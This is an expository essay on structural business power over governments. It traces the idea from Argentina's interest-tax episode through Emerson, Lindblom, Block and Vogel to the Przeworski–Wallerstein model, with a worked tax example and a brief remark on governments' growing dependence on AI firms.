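# Structural power and state dependence: from capital to AI

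## How a government can be constrained by what it needs

In political economy, structural power is the influence an actor has because of its place in the economy, rather than through lobbying. Scholars mostly apply the term to business in market democracies, where jobs, incomes and tax revenue depend on the investment decisions of private firms and savers. Since the late 1960s, they have debated how much this dependence limits elected governments and how that could be determined.

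Argentina in the mid-2000s is a well-documented case. Interest on savings accounts, term deposits and bonds was exempt from income tax. The exemption dated from years when inflation exceeded interest rates, so savers' earnings existed only on paper. Economists of all schools thought the state should tax interest, and politicians in both main parties agreed. In February 2006 newspapers reported that the economy minister, Felisa Miceli, had asked a panel of experts to prepare a tax reform, which was expected to include a tax on interest. The next day President Néstor Kirchner said that no such panel existed, and no proposal followed.

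*The Politics of Revenue-Raising Tax Reform in Latin America* (Fairfield 2010), a study based on interviews with officials and business leaders, gives Miceli's explanation. She said a government would have to be very sure that the tax would not drive deposits out of the banks, and that at least ten more years should pass before anyone tried it. Savers had seen ten banks fail in 1980, the state swap their deposits for ten-year bonds around 1990, and accounts frozen in the 2001 crisis. The banks themselves had little influence on her decision. They had been close to the governments of the 1990s, but they had few friends in Kirchner's cabinet and kept a low profile for fear of public anger.

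The government had other reasons besides fear of flight. By Fairfield's rough estimate, the tax would have raised 0.08 percent of GDP in 2005, compared with about 0.3 percent in 1999, and the government also wanted to keep interest rates low. It is also uncertain whether savers would have fled. The tax agency gained full access to term deposit records in 2006, a step that had raised the same alarm in the 1990s, and deposits kept growing. The comparison is limited, though, because a tax cuts savers' returns and an inspection of records does not. Argentina later returned to the idea. Euromoney's *Argentina’s new tax plan aims to solve investment problem*, which uses bank data from October 2017, describes a new tax on individuals' interest on term deposits. By 2026 the exemption was in force, and it had grown to include deposits in foreign currency, according to Rinci, Cabanelas and colleagues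 (2026) in *International Tax 2026*.

### Why governments need private investment

Miceli's worry about deposits is a special case of a worry that every government in a market economy has. Hacker and Pierson (2002) trace the reasoning in *Business Power and Social Policy*. Firms decide where, when and how much to invest based on expected profit. If they expect none, they do not invest, and without investment they cannot produce goods or create jobs. Most citizens live on the wages that firms pay. The state also depends on investment because it taxes wages, profits and sales. When investment falls, those taxes bring in less while the state has to spend more on the unemployed. Voters then blame the government. Officials who want to keep their posts therefore have a reason to protect the profitability of investment, whether or not they like the people who profit.

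The pressure on the government is the sum of decisions that thousands of firms make separately, so nobody has to organize it. In Argentina, ordinary depositors made these decisions as well as companies. A saver in Buenos Aires who moved money to a bank in Uruguay did so to protect the money, not to influence the minister.

### Dependence, leverage and constraint

When a government needs something, whoever supplies it gets their way only if several other conditions also hold, and any of them can fail.

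A government's dependence on a supply is the loss it would suffer if the supply stopped, given how fast and how well it could replace it. Argentina's dependence on its financial markets was high in 1999. José Luis Machinea, then the incoming economy minister, told Fairfield that the new government had money for 45 days of debt payments and had to find about $20 billion. Dependence was lower after the 2001 crisis because there was less to lose. Bank deposits fell from 28 percent of GDP in 2000 to an average of 19 percent in 2003–2006.

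An actor has leverage over a government when it can credibly threaten to withhold something the government needs and can bear the consequences of doing so. A government can depend heavily on an industry that has very little leverage. Farm exports mattered a great deal to Argentina, yet governments repeatedly raised taxes on them between 2001 and 2007. Growers could not move their land abroad, and soy was so profitable that they had good reason to keep planting. A further increase in 2008 did fail, after sustained protests by producers. Investors who can move their capital do not always threaten to do so. Argentina raised its corporate tax rate from 20 to 35 percent, the highest in the region, when capital was highly mobile. Fairfield's *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* uses this episode to argue against theories that explain low taxes by mobility alone. Investors need a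 motive to leave as well as the means, and the motive depends on the particular tax.

Constraint is a difference in policy caused by dependence or leverage. Leverage does not always produce constraint. In 2005 Bolivia sharply raised taxes on the multinational companies that extracted its oil and gas. Fairfield judges that business had comparatively strong structural power in that dispute, but that mass mobilization in favour of the tax overwhelmed that power. A government may know that a measure will reduce investment and adopt it anyway, because it cares more about redistribution or fears protesters more than it fears investors.

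A government can also be constrained when no one has leverage over it in the strict sense. No single Argentine depositor was big enough to threaten Miceli, and the depositors as a body could not have agreed on a threat. Her expectation that each of them would react alone was enough to constrain her, and it would have constrained her even if she had misjudged them.

### Emerson's account of power and dependence

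The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, supplied the simplest general treatment of dependence. He objected to the habit of calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom, since someone who dominates one neighbour may defer to another. Power, for Emerson, belongs to a relation. Actor A depends on actor B to the extent that A values something B can provide, and the dependence shrinks as A finds it easier to get the same thing elsewhere, counting the cost of doing so. B's power over A is the amount of resistance on A's part that B could overcome, and Emerson set the two equal:

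power of B over A = dependence of A on B

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Emerson left the exact formula for dependence to be determined by observation. He specified only that dependence rises with the value of what is supplied and falls with the availability of alternatives. This is enough to compare cases, such as Argentina before and after 2001, but not to calculate how dependent a government is.

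Investors also need things from governments, above all access to a market and the legal right to operate in it, and this dependence gives governments power over them. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, points out that the largest players in American banking make most of their money in the United States, so they and the American authorities depend on each other. In Emerson's scheme, one side's advantage is the difference between the two powers. When the powers are equal, neither side dominates, but each can still make the other do a good deal.

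Emerson derived four ways an unequal relation might shift. A government that depends on investors can come to want less of what they supply, for instance by borrowing less. It can cultivate other sources, such as a public bank. It can give investors more reason to value what it offers them. Or it can help to close off the places they would otherwise go, which usually takes a coalition. Rich countries tried something of the sort after the 2008 financial crisis, when they pressed for an end to banking secrecy and the OECD, their joint economic organization, required Chile to loosen its secrecy rules as a condition of membership.

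Emerson's equations need to be applied with care when the weaker party is a state. They define B's power over A by A's dependence on B, but the soy growers show that a government can need a supply that its owners cannot cut off. Emerson also held that power shows itself only when the stronger party makes a demand that the other would rather refuse, but Argentina's savers made no demands.

### Structural and instrumental power

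Political scientists call the kind of influence the savers had structural power. Its counterpart is instrumental power, which is influence through lobbying, donations, access and personal ties. Fairfield suggests plainer names for the two, "investment power" and "political power".

Chile is an example of instrumental power working almost alone. Its tax agency had wanted access to taxpayers' checking accounts since the early 1990s, to catch undeclared income. A former director of the agency told Fairfield that there was no credible threat of disinvestment. When the agency gained access to records of interest payments in 1995, the only observed response was that people declared more interest. But Chilean business was united and had close ties to the parties of the right, and the agency got no access to checking accounts until 2009, when it still needed either the account holder's consent or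 a judge's authorization.

Lobbying and the fear of disinvestment are usually harder to separate. In February 1995, as a financial crisis spread from Mexico, Argentina's tax agency ordered banks to hand over information on all deposits above $12,000. Bankers immediately contacted the government, particularly the secretary of finance, who was a former president of their association. The order lasted one day. The bankers were lobbying, but they argued that frightened savers would pull their money out of the banks, and the economy minister seems to have believed them. Fairfield (2016) argues in *Structural Power in Latin America* that lobbying can strengthen or even create a fear of disinvestment. Businesses regularly warn that a tax will hurt investment, and ministers often dismiss the warning as self-serving. They are more likely to believe it when it comes from people with recognized technical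 expertise or people they know well.

A fall in investment, or the fear of one, is also an imprecise signal. Hacker and Pierson argue that it can put an issue on a government's agenda or rule out an option, but does not indicate what law officials should write. Firms that care about the details of a bill still have to lobby over them.

### The argument between the pluralists and their critics

These distinctions came out of a long dispute over how to study power. The pluralists, of whom the American political scientist Robert Dahl was the best known, studied decisions in open disputes, establishing what each group wanted and counting who won. Different groups won on different issues, so the pluralists concluded that power was dispersed and that business was one interest among many. Their first opponents replied that business people filled high offices, paid for campaigns and had influence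 with officials. By the mid-1970s, as Hacker and Pierson recount, that reply had become less convincing. These critics had overstated how far business controlled appointments, and had ignored both the votes that other groups could muster and the many issues on which firms disagreed.

A better objection was that counting who wins open disputes can mislead. Suppose that unions want a corporate tax of 35 percent and employers want 15, but the only bills before parliament would set it at 17 or 18. Parliament chooses 18. That counts as a loss for the employers, even though both bills were close to what they wanted and parliament never considered the unions' figure. Hacker and Pierson make the same argument with an abstract scale of policies. Counting votes doesn't show why those were the only bills before parliament, which is what matters most.

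According to the structural argument, governments avoid policies that they expect investors to punish. Marxists such as Fred Block and disillusioned pluralists such as Charles Lindblom reached this view at almost the same time. Lindblom held that business occupies a "privileged position" in every market democracy. But as Culpepper (2015) notes in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, scholars who stressed the state's dependence on capital struggled to explain why business so often loses. Welfare states grew, and some taxes on profits rose, over the objections of employers.

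Hacker and Pierson respond that structural power is stronger where officials find the threat of disinvestment more believable, so business should be expected to lose sometimes. This is right, but the idea explains nothing if every victory for business counts as proof of strong structural power and every defeat as proof of weak structural power. Researchers have to establish how much officials feared disinvestment independently of the outcome. Fairfield tried to do so for 82 tax proposals in Argentina, Bolivia and Chile, and for some that governments considered but never made, largely by asking the officials concerned. Their answers may be unreliable, since a minister may prefer to recall that she dropped a plan out of concern for depositors rather than because the president publicly disowned it. But interviews can still provide evidence about bills that were never introduced, for which there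 are no votes to count.

Governments now have a comparable stake in artificial intelligence. Private companies decide where to build data centres and on what terms to sell AI services, while governments look to that investment for growth and have begun to use the services in their own work. Three questions about this dependence need separate answers: how much a government would lose if the investment or the services stopped, whether any company could afford to stop them, and whether the dependence has already changed policy.

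## Lindblom's privileged position of business

Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist, helped build the pluralist theory that he later turned against. In 1976 he and Robert Dahl wrote a new introduction to their book *Politics, Economics and Welfare*, in which they called it a serious error to picture American politics as a competition among interest groups, because that picture left out the special position of businessmen. *Neo-Pluralism* (Manley 1983) treats the introduction as a turning point in pluralist thought. Lindblom developed the claim in the book *Politics and Markets* (1977) and the article "The Market as Prison" (1982).

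### The argument step by step

Lindblom begins with the decisions managers make besides how much to invest. They choose what technology to use, where to build a plant, how to organize the work and what to pay. Customers have little say in these decisions. They can refuse to buy a car, but they don't choose the town where the company builds it. Although voters did not elect them, managers perform public functions because jobs and incomes depend on these choices, as Blokland summarizes the point in *Politics is no Match for Business*.

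In a market system, governments cannot order managers to perform those functions. They can forbid a firm to pour waste into a river, but they cannot make it open a factory. They have to make the factory worth opening, and Lindblom thought economists underrated how much this takes. Sales alone had never been enough, so governments also supplied roads, schools, research, tariffs and tax breaks. The more they did so, the more their own standing depended on how the economy performed.

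An official who knows that a slump can bring down a government considers how almost every policy, environmental and foreign as well as tax, will affect business. "He does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so," Lindblom wrote, and he called the result the privileged position of business.

"The Market as Prison" deals with governments that press ahead anyway. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, asks why no party proposes to double the minimum wage overnight. If a government did this, a restaurant owner who could no longer cover the wage bill would lay off two waiters, and a manufacturer that had planned an extension would build it abroad. Each would have sufficient reason to act alone, without coordinating or intending to punish the government, but unemployment would rise and the government would take the blame. Political scientists call this reaction the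 market's automatic punishing recoil. It usually doesn't happen, because parties foresee it and leave the proposal out of their programmes. On Farrelly's reading, the market holds back change without stopping it completely.

### Block's state managers

The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion from within Marxism. His essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977, republished by Jacobin in 2020) criticizes Marxists who explained government policy by looking for the group of capitalists behind it. Block complained that many of them had even interpreted Watergate as a fight between two wings of the capitalist class. Such explanations work only if capitalists know what they want from the state and have people in place to get it.

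Block focused instead on state managers, the people who run the government. Even those who own no shares and distrust bankers need economic growth, which depends on business confidence, the judgement of many separate investors about whether conditions favour investment. State managers therefore avoid measures that would alarm investors, so a radical reform can fail even if capitalists do not mobilize against it. This explains how a cabinet of former trade unionists can end up protecting profits. The title of Jacobin's *The Ruling Class Doesn’t Rule — But It’s Got Veto Power* (2021) sums up Block's essay well, except that "veto" implies a collective decision, and Block's investors decide separately.

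Lindblom's official defers to business because he understands what the economy requires, whereas Block's state manager has to guess how confident businesses are. That confidence can fall at a rumour, before any bill exists, or over a measure that would not have harmed firms. Officials can also guess wrong, as Argentina's bankers did when they predicted that savers would flee if the tax agency saw their records.

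Block allowed that exceptional circumstances can loosen the constraint. Skocpol (1980), in a study of the New Deal, went further, arguing that neo-Marxists of all varieties gave too little weight to state and party organizations. Her objection also applies to Block's account. Two governments may face the same fall in confidence, but one with a disciplined majority and a capable civil service can respond with public works, while a weaker one may be able to offer only concessions to investors.

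### How much governments need private investors

The political scientist David Vogel rejected most of Lindblom's case. In *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987), he dissented from what he called a new conventional wisdom and argued that Lindblom exaggerated how much investment decisions affect the economy's performance. In a note, he cited a figure from *The Economist* that companies with 20 or fewer employees created two-thirds of all new American jobs between 1968 and 1976. This is a problem for Lindblom, whose book ends by claiming that the large private corporation does not fit democratic theory. If small firms create most of the jobs, a government can risk offending a large one.

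The objection does not rule out the recoil, however. A pizza parlour owner is also a private investor, who decides whether to open another parlour. The government depends on thousands of such owners, much as Argentina's government depended on its savers.

Vogel also thought that Lindblom underestimated politicians' means of steering business decisions. The arms industry offers some support for this. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, describes how the American armed services kept staffs large enough to form a second hierarchy alongside the contractors' own managers, checking costs, business decisions and designs. Lindblom had cited defence firms as proof that companies will accept close control in return for assured profits. McNaugher agreed that they accepted it, but pointed out that many of them had no other customer, and so no outside option if they refused the government's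 terms. Firms with civilian markets were harder to control. In the early years of nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Commission offered companies assured profits to build experimental plants, but only a few accepted, and without much enthusiasm.

Lindblom's premise that governments must induce businesses and cannot command them holds for a firm that can sell elsewhere, but much less for one that cannot. Even when a firm can sell elsewhere, it matters how much the government must give up to induce it. A government that secures investment by building a road it would have built anyway has given up very little.

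### When voters want growth too

A defender of market democracy might say that Lindblom has merely described accountability. Voters want jobs and rising incomes, so a minister who drops a tax because it would reduce employment is serving them. On this view, business gets its way only because it happens to want the same thing.

Lindblom's answer was that business helps to shape what voters want. He thought it possible that voters judged firms by standards they had learned from the firms, and he asked for more research on this. His own experience is a small example of how unequal the means of persuasion were. In February 1978 the oil company Mobil bought an advertisement in *The New York Times* to criticize his book. According to Blokland, Lindblom asked the newspaper for space to reply and learned that he would have to buy an advertisement too, which he could not afford. But voters might care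 just as much about growth if companies stopped advertising, because most people want a job without anyone persuading them.

It is better to take voters' wishes as given and ask what prevents a government from satisfying them. Part of the damage from a doubled minimum wage comes from scarcity and would occur whoever owned the firms, since even a cooperative owned by its workers would fail if wages exceeded its revenue. Business power explains a different loss, which occurs when investors don't build a factory that could have paid the higher wage and covered its costs, because they can earn more elsewhere. Under another arrangement, voters could have had both the wage and the factory. Lindblom likewise separated markets from private ownership. He considered having governments buy an industry's output and resell it to consumers, so that officials would steer production while the firms continued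 to compete.

The objection therefore refutes any version of the argument that counts every economic cost as a victory for business. It does not settle how much profit investors will give up before they cut back, which Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein later modeled formally.

### What workers can withhold

Vogel observed that business is not the only group that needs inducements. Reviewers had made a stronger version of this point soon after Lindblom's book came out, and Blokland recounts two of their reviews. Cedric Sandford thought Lindblom's low estimate of union power would seem odd to a British reader, since British unions appeared to control output and employment as much as business did. Alan Wolfe pointed to the strikes and Communist parties of Italy and France as evidence that capital could not do whatever it liked.

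In a passage quoted in a July 1978 review in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom suggested that union power might become "too much" for private enterprise to survive long before it equalled the position of business. The economy keeps running when investors win large concessions, but when unions win them, investment falls and union members lose jobs. Blokland believes that British history proved Lindblom right, because Margaret Thatcher's governments followed the strikes of the 1970s and union membership fell from 13 million in 1979 to 6.4 million in 2021. This is weaker evidence than Blokland thinks. The decline shows that unions lost a political fight, which could have happened even if firms had been willing to keep investing alongside them. Firms invest in Sweden and Denmark, where most employees still belong to a union.

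The more durable difference is that strikers, unlike investors, have to organize. A strike works only if many workers join, and each loses pay while it lasts. Workers can also leave individually, as many did in Brandenburg, in eastern Germany, after reunification. Their departure hurt the state and helps explain why officials there were so pleased to find a large employer.

Voters have a different kind of power, because the recoil hurts officials only when voters blame them for it. If voters instead blamed the company that cancelled the plant, the minister would have little to fear. Voters can also frighten a government more than investors do, as the Bolivian gas dispute of 2005 showed.

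### A divided business community

Firms often want opposing policies. A tariff that protects steelmakers, for example, raises costs for carmakers. Such conflicts are a serious problem for the view that business governs as a united class, but less so for Lindblom and Block, who assume that investors act separately. Hacker and Pierson point out that when a policy harms some firms and helps others, investment gives officials a mixed signal. The structural argument therefore predicts weak pressure over the steel tariff and strong pressure over a measure that lowers profits almost everywhere. Lindblom added that disputes among firms stay within limits because no firm questions private property. He was probably right, but the claim is hard to test because parliaments rarely consider proposals to abolish private property.

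Companies spend heavily on lobbying even though, on Lindblom's account, fear of disinvestment leads officials to look after them unasked. Blokland gives an estimate of 12,000 registered lobbyists in Washington in 2021, with a combined budget of about $3.7 billion. Some of that money goes on fights between companies, and some on the details of laws, which fear of disinvestment does not settle. Besides this fear, Lindblom also counted the money companies could put into politics, the staff they already employed and their executives' easy access to ministers.

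Vogel concluded that corporations have considerable power but that the ordinary theory of interest groups can explain it. In a shorter essay, *The new political science of corporate power* (1987), he lists what pluralists expect business power to depend on: public opinion, the performance of the economy, companies' political skills and resources, and the strength of rival groups. The performance of the economy does not fit well with the others. If employers got more from a government in a recession than in a boom, with the same lobbyists and the same budget, Lindblom's mechanism would explain why: officials fear a further fall in investment more when jobs are already scarce. Lindblom's theory has to allow for such variation, as Hacker and Pierson insist, but *Politics and Markets* says too little about when the pressure will be strong.

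### Tesla in Brandenburg

Blokland illustrates the privileged position of business with Tesla's agreement in November 2019 to build its first European factory at Grünheide in Brandenburg. By his figures, Tesla had invested about five billion euros by the spring of 2022 and planned to start with 12,000 employees, about 1 percent of the state's 1.1 million workers. At least a third of the new employees were to commute from Poland. The immediate economic stake was modest, but supporters expected up to 40,000 jobs eventually. Jörg Steinbach, the state's Social Democratic economy minister, spoke of a unique chance to catch up with Bavaria.

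Much of the eagerness was structural in Lindblom's sense. Brandenburg wanted employers before Musk asked for anything, and nobody had to bribe or pressure Steinbach, who posted his own aerial photographs of the building site on Twitter. National politicians were just as welcoming, responding to the prospect of investment even though the factory would compete with Germany's own carmakers. Steinbach told an interviewer that Musk had promised to respect German labour law, and one commenter asked why a company in Germany should need to promise that.

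The bargain over the site differed from the recoil because a single company could choose among several places that wanted it. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, a neighbouring state, had also held talks with Tesla, and its politicians later argued over who was to blame for the failure of those talks. Tesla had more leverage at that stage than after it had put billions into buildings it could not move, though it could still decide how far to expand.

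Musk and his company also lobbied. On a visit in September 2020 he met the federal ministers for the economy, health and research, along with Steinbach and the state's premier. In the spring of 2021 Tesla submitted a paper to the regional administrative court, arguing that German permit procedures were too slow for projects that combat climate change. Officials who simply wanted to keep investors happy could not have guessed that complaint. The meetings are harder to classify, since Musk used them to press his case but ministers made time for him because he was building a factory.

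Policy did not always follow Tesla's wishes. Changes to zoning plans, access roads and a railway station that had to move two kilometres all served the factory, and officials allowed building to go ahead on provisional permits. But residents and environmental groups used their rights to object and appeal, and at the start of 2022 Tesla still had no final permit. The factory opened in March 2022, eight months after production should have begun. Tesla's supporters nevertheless considered the process fast. A federal commissioner for small business had already praised the authorities and courts for their speed, and the local newspaper called the construction time a record.

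Blokland does not compare Tesla's treatment with how Brandenburg would treat a less famous company that asked to clear 300 hectares of forest and draw large amounts of water in one of the driest parts of Germany. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether dependence on Tesla changed policy, because the provisional permits may be standard German practice. The roads and the station do not show this either, since any factory with 12,000 workers would need them.

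## Przeworski and Wallerstein's model of dependence on investors

Lindblom and Block argued that governments hold back for fear of losing investment, but neither worked out how much income a government could redistribute before investment fell. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein took up that question with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). They concluded that a government can shift almost any share of owners' consumption to wage earners without losing investment, provided it uses suitable taxes that are already in force. Investment does fall while owners expect the taxes but do not yet pay them.

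Wallerstein took Przeworski's course on the Marxist theory of the state at the University of Chicago in 1974. According to Frieden and Przeworski's *General Introduction* to Wallerstein's selected works, Wallerstein and Przeworski both came to think that the theory misunderstood the capitalist economy, and Wallerstein went to train in the university's economics department, that of Milton Friedman and George Stigler. He and Przeworski later tested a thesis shared by Marxist and neoclassical theorists, that under capitalism every government has to respect the essential claims of those who own productive wealth. The opening pages of *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* set out the Marxist version, in which elections cannot alter this limit because the system imposes it on whoever holds office.

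### The earlier models of wage and tax restraint

Workers in several European countries won the vote but did not use it to confiscate property, although nineteenth-century writers as far apart as Macaulay and Marx had expected them to. Left-wing critics of social democracy attributed this to propaganda or betrayal by labour leaders, but Przeworski and Wallerstein thought it more likely that workers had understood their own interests.

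Their first model, which Przeworski describes in the same volume, has many identical, competing firms and a single union that covers all workers. The union chooses labour's share of what the firms produce, and the firms then decide how much to invest. Workers spend everything they earn, so all investment comes out of profits. If the union takes a larger share, firms invest less, and workers gain now but can consume less later. A union that foresees this asks for less than it could get, unless workers can take over the firms and run them. The bargain holds as long as everyone is patient enough and investment is productive enough.

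Przeworski and Wallerstein extended this reasoning to a government that represents labour, which would also restrain its taxes. Przeworski repeated the point many years later in an interview with Phenomenal World. He said that even a completely pro-labour government has to moderate taxes because it knows that raising them will reduce investment and therefore everyone's future consumption.

If this claim covers high taxes of every kind, it conflicts with the 1988 article. The two are consistent if Przeworski meant a tax increase that owners anticipate, or a tax on the profits they reinvest as well as on those they spend. A government can spare firms that invest by taxing owners according to what they do with their profits, but a union that raises wages takes money from firms whether or not they would have invested it.

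### Taxes already in force

In the 1988 model, wage earners and owners of capital divide what the economy produces for consumption. Owners decide how much to invest, and the government sets taxes and transfers. Przeworski and Wallerstein found that, with appropriate taxes and transfers, owners would remain willing to invest under virtually any division between the two groups. They concluded that the theory of structural dependence is false "in a static sense".

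A later article, *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995), identifies a tax on uninvested profits as the kind that achieves this. An owner pays it on profits she takes out of the business to spend. She pays nothing on profits she puts into new machines, and she pays tax on the profits from those machines only when she spends them.

Suppose the tax rate is 50 percent. An owner who spends 100 of profit today can buy 50 worth of goods. If she invests the 100 instead, she postpones the tax and keeps half of what the investment later pays. The tax halves what she can have both now and later, so waiting is exactly as attractive as it would be without the tax. The state is in effect a partner in her business, since it gives up 50 of revenue when she invests 100 and then takes half of whatever the investment brings in.

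In this static case the government depends on private investment as much as before, but if it chooses the right tax, this dependence hardly constrains how it divides consumption.

### A worked example

A simple example, with numbers invented for this report, shows both of the 1988 results. An owner has profits of 100 and two periods in which to consume. She invests an amount *I* in the first period and gets the same amount back in the second, a gross return of 1, so she invests only to have something to live on later. She values consumption in each period by its square root, so each extra unit is worth less to her than the one before. In the second period she has no reason to invest, so she spends everything she has.

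Let the tax on uninvested profits be *t*₁ in the first period and *t*₂ in the second. The owner chooses *I* to make this sum as large as possible:

√[(1 − *t*₁)(100 − *I*)] + √[(1 − *t*₂)*I*]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*I* / (100 − *I*) = (1 − *t*₂) / (1 − *t*₁)

The right-hand side compares the share she keeps later with the share she keeps now. If the two tax rates are equal, the right-hand side is 1 and she invests 50, whatever the rate. The table gives the results for several taxes.

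| Tax | Invested | Owner consumes now | Owner consumes later | State collects now | State collects later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% on uninvested profits, both periods | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% on uninvested profits, both periods | 50 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| 0% now, 50% later on uninvested profits | 33.3 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 50% on all receipts, both periods | 16.7 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 50 | 8.3 |

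The state can tax away a steady 90 percent of what the owner would otherwise consume and give it to wage earners, and she will still invest 50. She loses her reason to invest only at 100 percent, because she would then consume nothing whatever she did.

The tax on all receipts does far more harm, cutting investment by two thirds although its rate is only 50 percent. It has no deduction for investment, so the state takes half of the 100 before the owner decides anything and then half of whatever she gets back. The example exaggerates the harm, because the second charge taxes the money she originally invested as well as any gain. Real profit taxes usually let firms deduct the cost of a machine over several years, so they fall somewhere between the two designs.

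The last row of the table shows that Lindblom was right about high taxes on capital, at least for the tax in that row. The third row shows that a government could take much more from the owner with a different tax.

### Taxes that owners expect

The other result of the 1988 article is that policies which redistribute income may not reduce investment once they are in place, but those same policies do reduce it while owners anticipate them. In the example, an owner who expects a future tax of 50 percent spends more while spending is still untaxed, and investment drops from 50 to 33.3. The state has collected nothing by then, and there is less to tax once the tax takes effect.

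An expected rise in the tax rate reduces investment, while the level of the rate has no effect. If the rate were 50 percent now and the owner expected it to fall to zero, she would invest 66.7, more than with no tax. If it were 50 percent now and she expected it to rise to 75, she would invest 33.3, the same as when she expects a rise from zero to 50.

This helps explain why politicians are nervous about tax proposals that may never be enacted, as Kirchner was about the tax on interest. The model concerns a different tax, but the timing fits, since savers who believed the newspapers had a reason to act at once, whereas the treasury would have had to wait for its revenue. Share prices respond even faster. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a former president of Brazil, told Przeworski that the stock market had constrained him more than Congress or public opinion had.

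A government can shorten the wait by applying a tax from the day it announces it. This is difficult for a party that has campaigned for the tax, because investors hear about it when voters do. If the government instead phases the tax in gradually, owners expect further rises until the phase-in ends.

How owners respond to an expected tax depends on how willing they are to shift consumption from one period to another. The owner in the example is quite willing, because she values consumption by its square root. Had she valued it by its logarithm, she would have invested 50 with or without the expected tax. The later tax discourages saving because each unit saved buys less, but it also encourages saving because it leaves her poorer in the second period. With a logarithm, these two effects cancel exactly. An owner who cared even more about steady consumption would respond to the expected tax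 by investing more. For example, she would invest 58.6 if she valued consumption by minus its reciprocal.

So in this example the size of the fall in investment can vary, and whether investment falls or rises depends on the owner's tastes. In 1994 the political scientist Bruce Talbot Coram, citing Jon Elster, wrote that there was very little data on how investors move profits in response to different tax rates.

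### Capital that can move abroad

The owner in the example can only spend her money or invest it at home, but real owners can also invest abroad. This had become much easier by the time Wallerstein and Przeworski returned to the subject. *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* reports that exports and imports of capital had grown twice as fast as trade in goods since 1980, and that Japan, Italy, France, the Scandinavian countries and others had recently freed their financial markets.

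Wallerstein and Przeworski nevertheless argued that capital mobility tightens the constraint on governments only when investors expect taxes to rise. As long as taxes are stable, a government can raise substantial revenue by taxing uninvested profits without affecting private investment, whether or not capital can leave.

The constructed example can show why if we add two assumptions. The government treats money sent abroad as profit the owner has not invested, and it cannot tax what that money later earns. At a steady tax rate of 50 percent, an owner who sends 100 abroad pays 50 when the money leaves and eventually has 50 to spend. If she invests the 100 at home, she pays 50 at the end and also has 50 to spend, so she will choose whichever country offers the better return before tax. If the rate is zero now and she expects it to be 50 percent later, she keeps all of the 100 she sends abroad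 but only 50 of the 100 she invests at home, so she will send abroad everything she does not spend.

Assuming logarithmic utility is also less reassuring when capital can move abroad. An owner who wants her money for later, and so would never have spent it early, can now save it in another country. Home investment can therefore fall even if she is unwilling to shift her consumption over time. This may partly explain why the stock market constrained governments so much less before the 1970s, a question Przeworski said in his interview he could not answer.

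Coram (1994), in *Structural Dependence*, was less confident that governments had this much room. He called the 1988 model "very sensitive to a set of restrictive assumptions" and asked what tax rate would give workers the most consumption out of profits when capital could leave. The leading industrial countries had exported an average of $52 billion of capital a year in the 1970s and $444 billion in 1989. For example, if every percentage point of tax drove away 1 percent of a country's original capital, a tax of 50 percent on what remained would raise the most, and a tax of 80 percent would raise no more than one of 20 percent.

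Coram's model holds wages fixed. A referee pointed out that wages would fall as investment left, making matters worse for workers in the countries that lost capital. This effect on wages matters wherever a tax makes investing at home less rewarding than investing abroad. A steady tax on uninvested profits avoids that problem only if the government can charge it on money that leaves the country.

Wallerstein and Przeworski also questioned the usual explanation for why most rich countries had cut their corporate and top income tax rates since 1975, which was that capital had become more mobile. Their model shows that governments could have kept taxing capital in a different way, but this does not rule out an effect of mobility on the taxes governments were actually using, few of which exempted reinvested profits altogether. Estonia has come close since 2000 by taxing company profits only when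 firms distribute them. Meanwhile, corporate tax rates have fallen across the advanced economies, as d'Albis and Bénassy-Quéré note, and in the 16 rich democracies that Swank studied in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, low business investment was associated with reductions in corporate tax burdens.

Economists have also asked why taxes on capital income have survived. *Can Capital Income Taxes Survive in Open Economies?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, doubts that a few countries could solve the problem by agreeing on rates, because capital could still leave the group. It instead considers the credits that governments give their residents for tax paid abroad. If a company's home country charges 35 percent and credits the tax paid elsewhere, a host country has little reason to charge only 20 percent, because the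 home country would collect the other 15 percent.

A more recent model also implies that open borders matter less than people suppose, but its results are much less favorable to taxing capital. Gross, Klein and Makris (2020), in *Residence- and source-based capital taxation in open economies with infinitely-lived consumers*, found that in the long run governments competing for capital tax it at the same rate as governments of closed economies, which is zero. This doesn't refute Wallerstein and Przeworski, whose claim concerns uninvested profits and what a government could do if it wished to redistribute, but it does show that removing the threat of capital flight would not by itself lead every government to tax capital.

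### Governments that cannot commit or collect

The static result requires owners to believe that the tax rate will stay where it is, but any government has a reason to raise it unexpectedly. Suppose the owner in the example expects no tax, invests 50, and then faces an unannounced rate of 50 percent in the second period. The state collects 25 and loses no investment, whereas with an announced tax it would have collected 16.7. Owners who know this will not much trust a promise of low or stable taxes, and their distrust reduces investment as much as an announced rise would. Even a government that intends to keep its promise may lose the next election to one that does not.

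Azam et al. (2009) built a model in which owners learn gradually what kind of government they face. Firms in the modern sector bear a risk premium, an extra cost that reduces their profits, and the premium falls as the government's political reputation improves. The premium may therefore be high under a new government because of how its predecessors behaved, even if its own plans are modest.

Przeworski lived in Chile during Salvador Allende's first year as president, 1970–71. His interviewer described the collapse that followed as a capital strike, in which investment stopped in response to Allende's policies. Przeworski instead talked about the governing coalition. He thought Allende's programme was reasonably moderate, but Allende did not control his supporters, many of whom pressed him to go further and to break the law. The two accounts are compatible, since a moderate programme would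 have done little to reassure owners if they judged the government by what its most radical members wanted.

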